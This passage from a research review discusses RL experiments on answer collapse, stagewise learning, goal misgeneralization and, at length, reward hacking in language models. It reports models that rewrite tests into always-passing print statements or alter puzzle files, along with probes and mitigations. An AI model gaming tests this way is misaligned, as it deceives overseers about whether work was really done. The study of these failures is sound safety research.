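Ding also tried to suppress the shared direction by adding a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across problems. Seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of 24 did when it was large enough. Unexpectedly, accuracy still fell to chance. The network confidently answered + to some problems and − to others according to an arbitrary rule, apparently because another direction that moves many answers at once had taken over. The bonus would have looked like a complete success if Ding had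 measured only how often the network gives the same answer to everything.

Ding didn't test any pretrained language models. The shared direction is a plausible explanation for the collapse in Qwen, but nobody has yet shown that removing it there would help.

### Stages on the way to the cheese

A setting can also change the order in which a network learns things. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to move a mouse to cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. Reaching the cheese in T moves earns a reward of γᵀ⁻¹, where γ is the discount factor, so shorter paths earn more. The cheese can be anywhere in a fraction α of the episodes and is always in the top-left corner in the rest.

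The researchers describe four stages that the policy can go through:

| Stage | What the mouse does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is |
| 2a | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner |
| 2b | Takes a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese if it can |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese |

They trained networks at all 12 combinations of α (0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7) and γ (0.97, 0.98 or 0.99), using 14 or 15 seeds for each. All the networks reached stage 1 early, but those with a higher γ took longer to move on to stage 2b.

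An example suggests why. Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner and the mouse starts five rows below it and five columns to the right. A shortest path takes 10 moves. A mouse in stage 1 takes about 12.5 on average, because it keeps bumping into a wall once it has reached the top row or the left column. The wasted moves reduce the reward by about 7% when γ is 0.97 but by only a little over 2% when it is 0.99, so there is less to gain from leaving stage 1 at the higher γ.

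Some networks skipped stage 2b and went directly from stage 1 to stage 3. This happened in every run with γ at 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, and in some runs with γ at 0.98 and α at 0.7. A high γ reduces the benefit of stage 2b, and a high α increases the benefit of stage 3 because the cheese is more often off the path to the corner, which probably explains why these networks skipped stage 2b.

Elliott and colleagues account for the stages with a theory in which learning trades off regret against complexity. Regret, G, is how far the average reward falls short of the best possible. They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, ℓ, which is roughly how precisely the weights have to be set to keep the regret at its current level. In the idealized theory, a simple policy gives way to a more complex one with less regret after n episodes, where

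n / ln n = (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) / (G₁ − G₂).

Raising γ makes the difference in regret smaller, so the change comes later. In 25 networks trained with α at 0.6 and γ at 0.98, the estimated coefficient averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. This fits the prediction that later policies are more complex. But the theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and exactly how it relates to ordinary training is still unknown.

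The coefficient is a kind of internal evidence, because it comes from the weights and not just from behavior, but it doesn't identify a circuit or show which part of the network tracks the cheese. It also fell gradually during stage 3 while the policy barely changed, so two networks can have different coefficients and still behave alike.

Comparing a network trained at γ = 0.97 with one trained at γ = 0.99 after the same number of steps may only show that one is a stage ahead. The networks trained at γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7 offer a more interesting comparison, because some passed through stage 2b and others skipped it despite identical settings. If the two groups still differed internally at stage 3, the path they took would have had a lasting effect.

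### Rare levels and the wrong goal

If the cheese is always in the corner during training, nothing distinguishes the goal of reaching the cheese from that of reaching the corner. A policy that learns to reach the corner will look fine until someone moves the cheese. In this failure, called goal misgeneralization, the policy remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, from 0.001% to 10%, in three kinds of maze. They judged whether a policy had learned the right goal by its average return on distinguishing levels. With standard training, policies pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in the corner maze and in a game with keys and chests. In a maze where the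 cheese usually sat on a dish, about 1% was enough. Below the threshold, the policies still did well on ordinary levels and were good at reaching the wrong goal, so they had learned to navigate.

Rare levels may not be enough to rule out a policy that ignores the cheese. If the highest possible return on any level is 1, such a policy loses at most α on average. When α is 0.001, it comes within 0.001 of the best possible score, so training that stops within that margin of the optimum could still produce it.

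The threshold also depends on how training chooses its levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried methods in which an adversary selects the levels where the policy seems to fall furthest short. In the corner maze, all of these methods produced the right goal when only 1% of the levels in the original mixture were distinguishing. At that share, an adversarially trained policy would contrast sharply with a standard one, but much of the difference could come from the data, because the adversary shows the policy a far higher share of distinguishing levels than the original 1%.

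These results cover only behavior. Researchers could compare the policies' internals to test whether the policy trained on too few distinguishing levels still represents the position of the cheese but does not use it, or never learned to represent it.

### Reward hacking from a few bad examples

Reinforcement learning can also bring out a difference that was almost undetectable beforehand. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles as two code files, one with the puzzle and one with a test for the solution. A model could earn the reward by finding a correct expression, or hack it by changing the puzzle or rewriting the test so that it always passed.

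The researchers used OpenAI's o4-mini to write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those, or roughly 190, had passed by cheating. Models fine-tuned on this data still almost never hacked. But several began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually hacked 96% of the time.

To get a minimal pair, Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning and then ran the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. This comparison is much better than one with a model that had no fine-tuning, because that model would also lack the roughly 15,400 honest examples.

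A simplified calculation suggests why so few examples matter. Suppose the model hacks with probability h and always gets the reward when it does, while an honest attempt succeeds with probability s. By the same reasoning as for the majority vote, the average push toward hacking is

h(1 − h)(1 − s).

If s is 0.5, the push is about 0.005 for a model that hacks 1% of the time and about 0.00005, a hundred times weaker, for one that hacks 0.01% of the time. A test with a few dozen answers could easily miss this difference in hacking rates, but the difference would still affect reinforcement learning.

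Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheating examples in a fixed set of 2,000, using 5%, 10% or 20%. Three small models started to hack later with 5% than with the higher shares. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only the timing, since all three versions eventually hacked about 80% of the time. For Qwen2.5-3B, the hacking rate leveled off at about 19% with 5% cheating examples and at roughly 45% to 52% with 10% or 20%.

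They conclude that the share of cheating examples is what matters. But with a fixed total, a larger share also means a larger number, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Adding honest examples to a fixed set of 100 cheating ones would separate them. The result also varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero even after fine-tuning on the contaminated data.

If each setting was run only once, a difference in when the two runs start to hack is weak evidence that the setting caused it. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that hacking started at substantially different points in repeated runs of the same training recipe, and that the initial hacking rate alone didn't determine when it started. Chance probably plays a part, because a rare hack can't earn a reward until the model happens to try it. The gap between 96% and nearly zero is harder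 to attribute to chance, though repeat runs would still help.

The work of Deng and colleagues also suggests that the order of training scenarios is a promising setting to vary in future pairs. They used a simulator of reward hacking to search for better orders, and found some that let training run 96.6% longer without hacking. Two runs that differed only in this order would use the same scenarios, so the content of the data couldn't explain a difference between them.

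### Mistakes that many problems share

In Ding's simulations, shared weights let one answer spread to every problem. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) found that shared weights can also affect which mistakes reinforcement learning amplifies. The researchers used a small transformer that multiplied single digits. For each of the 64 problems, a faulty checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer, which did not change the checker's error rate.

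Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the probability on accepted answers was on the wrong one. This share fell to 2.5% after training when every problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the share after training averaged 16% across ten seeds.

The second average is misleading because one of the ten runs ended at 56%, while the median was 11%, below the starting level. The difference between the two conditions is more reliable because it had the same direction at every learning rate where training converged. However, the learning rate determined whether the wrong answers became more or less common than before.

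The explanation is that problems that accept the wrong answer raise its probability on all problems, while problems that reject it lower that probability. To test this, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, starting from the same answer probabilities. Each doubling of the number of problems that shared a wrong answer then raised the measure by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 in the transformer. This is good causal evidence that shared parameters matter, though it doesn't show which weights produce the effect.

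### Inside a model that learns to hack

Few studies of reward hacking look inside the models. One that does is *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026), which trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems. In one version, the model could rewrite the function that tested its code, though nothing in the prompt suggested doing so. In the other version, it couldn't. The researchers then gave all the models access to the test function and measured how often they cheated:

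| Model | Trained without access | Trained with access |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 2.5% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.9% | 78.9% |

Hacking rose unevenly. In about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own code failed. They then returned to trying to solve the problems. After about step 25, they started replacing the tests with simple print statements, which always passed. This pattern appeared with all five seeds for both models.

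Besides switching access on or off, Wu and Tang tested limits from 50 down to 10 on how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. Both models returned to hacking sooner with a lower limit, as the simple formula predicts, since making honest rewards scarcer has a similar effect to lowering s. These runs provide a series of close pairs in which both members can hack and only the supply of honest rewards differs.

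For the internal comparison, the researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed in whether the speaker took an illegitimate shortcut. They used the average difference in activations between the two kinds of sentence as a "shortcut" direction. They made similar directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated, and none of the sentences were about code.

The shortcut score rose along with hacking in the models with access and stayed flat in those without it. It also separated hacking answers from other answers, scoring 97 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Control directions for wordiness, formality and code style scored 51 to 57. The directions hardly changed during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to those in the original model, so a shift in the directions doesn't explain the result.

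This evidence is still correlational. A model may represent "shortcut" as a result of having just written a test that always passes, in which case the representation didn't cause the cheating. Measuring the score before the model commits to a strategy would help distinguish cause from effect.

Wu and Tang also lowered the reward for answers with a high shortcut score, which cut Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9%. This shows the score is useful for detecting hacks, but not that the direction causes them. A penalty based on another language model's judgment, made without access to the activations, lowered the rate to 31.6%.

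A more direct test was to remove the shortcut direction from the activations while the model generated answers during training. Hacking fell only to 72.3% in Phi-4-mini and 53.4% in Llama. The direction may therefore contribute to hacking, but confirming this would require a control that removes a random direction instead.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) measured the similarity between the main directions of the weight updates at steps 20 and 80. The similarity was about 0.8 in a run without hacking and roughly 0.2 lower in a run with hacking. However, the direction might also change when a model learns any new strategy, including a legitimate one. A run that suddenly learned a legitimate method would be a useful comparison.

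### Changing a KL weight or a line of the prompt

A KL penalty is an obvious candidate for a minimal pair, because a researcher can vary its weight β smoothly. But there is a theoretical reason to expect less from it than one might think. If training reached the exact optimum, the probability of answer y would be

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the original model and r(y) is the reward. An honest answer and a successful hack both have r = 1, so the ratio between them would stay the same for any β. Li and colleagues use this result as their baseline. When a different KL weight does change the mix of honest and hacked answers, the reason must lie in how training approaches the optimum, such as the effects of shared weights or stopping early.

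So far, experiments with KL weights give only behavioral evidence. He et al. varied the KL penalty, along with several other settings, in models that rewarded their own confidence or agreement. Nearly all the settings eventually led to a decline, and they differed mainly in when it began. Two runs could therefore look like opposites at step 500 and the same at step 2,000. In a different kind of task, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that lowering the KL weight during training worked better than keeping it fixed, and that periodically replacing the reference model with the current one worked better still.

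Changing a line of the prompt can have a larger effect. Inoculation prompting means telling a model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable, then leaving that line out later. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to hack without the line also became more misaligned in other ways. Models that learned to hack with the line were much less misaligned, scoring about the same as models that had never hacked.

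In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles, adding a similar line to the prompt and later removing it nearly eliminated hacking, but the model also solved fewer puzzles honestly early in training. They measured only behavior, and the results from *Shallow Beliefs* are also behavioral.

The inoculated and ordinary hackers in *Shallow Beliefs* would be a particularly good pair for comparing internal features. Both learned to hack, so features that represent only the hack should appear in both models. The features that differ would be better candidates for what turns reward hacking into broader misalignment.
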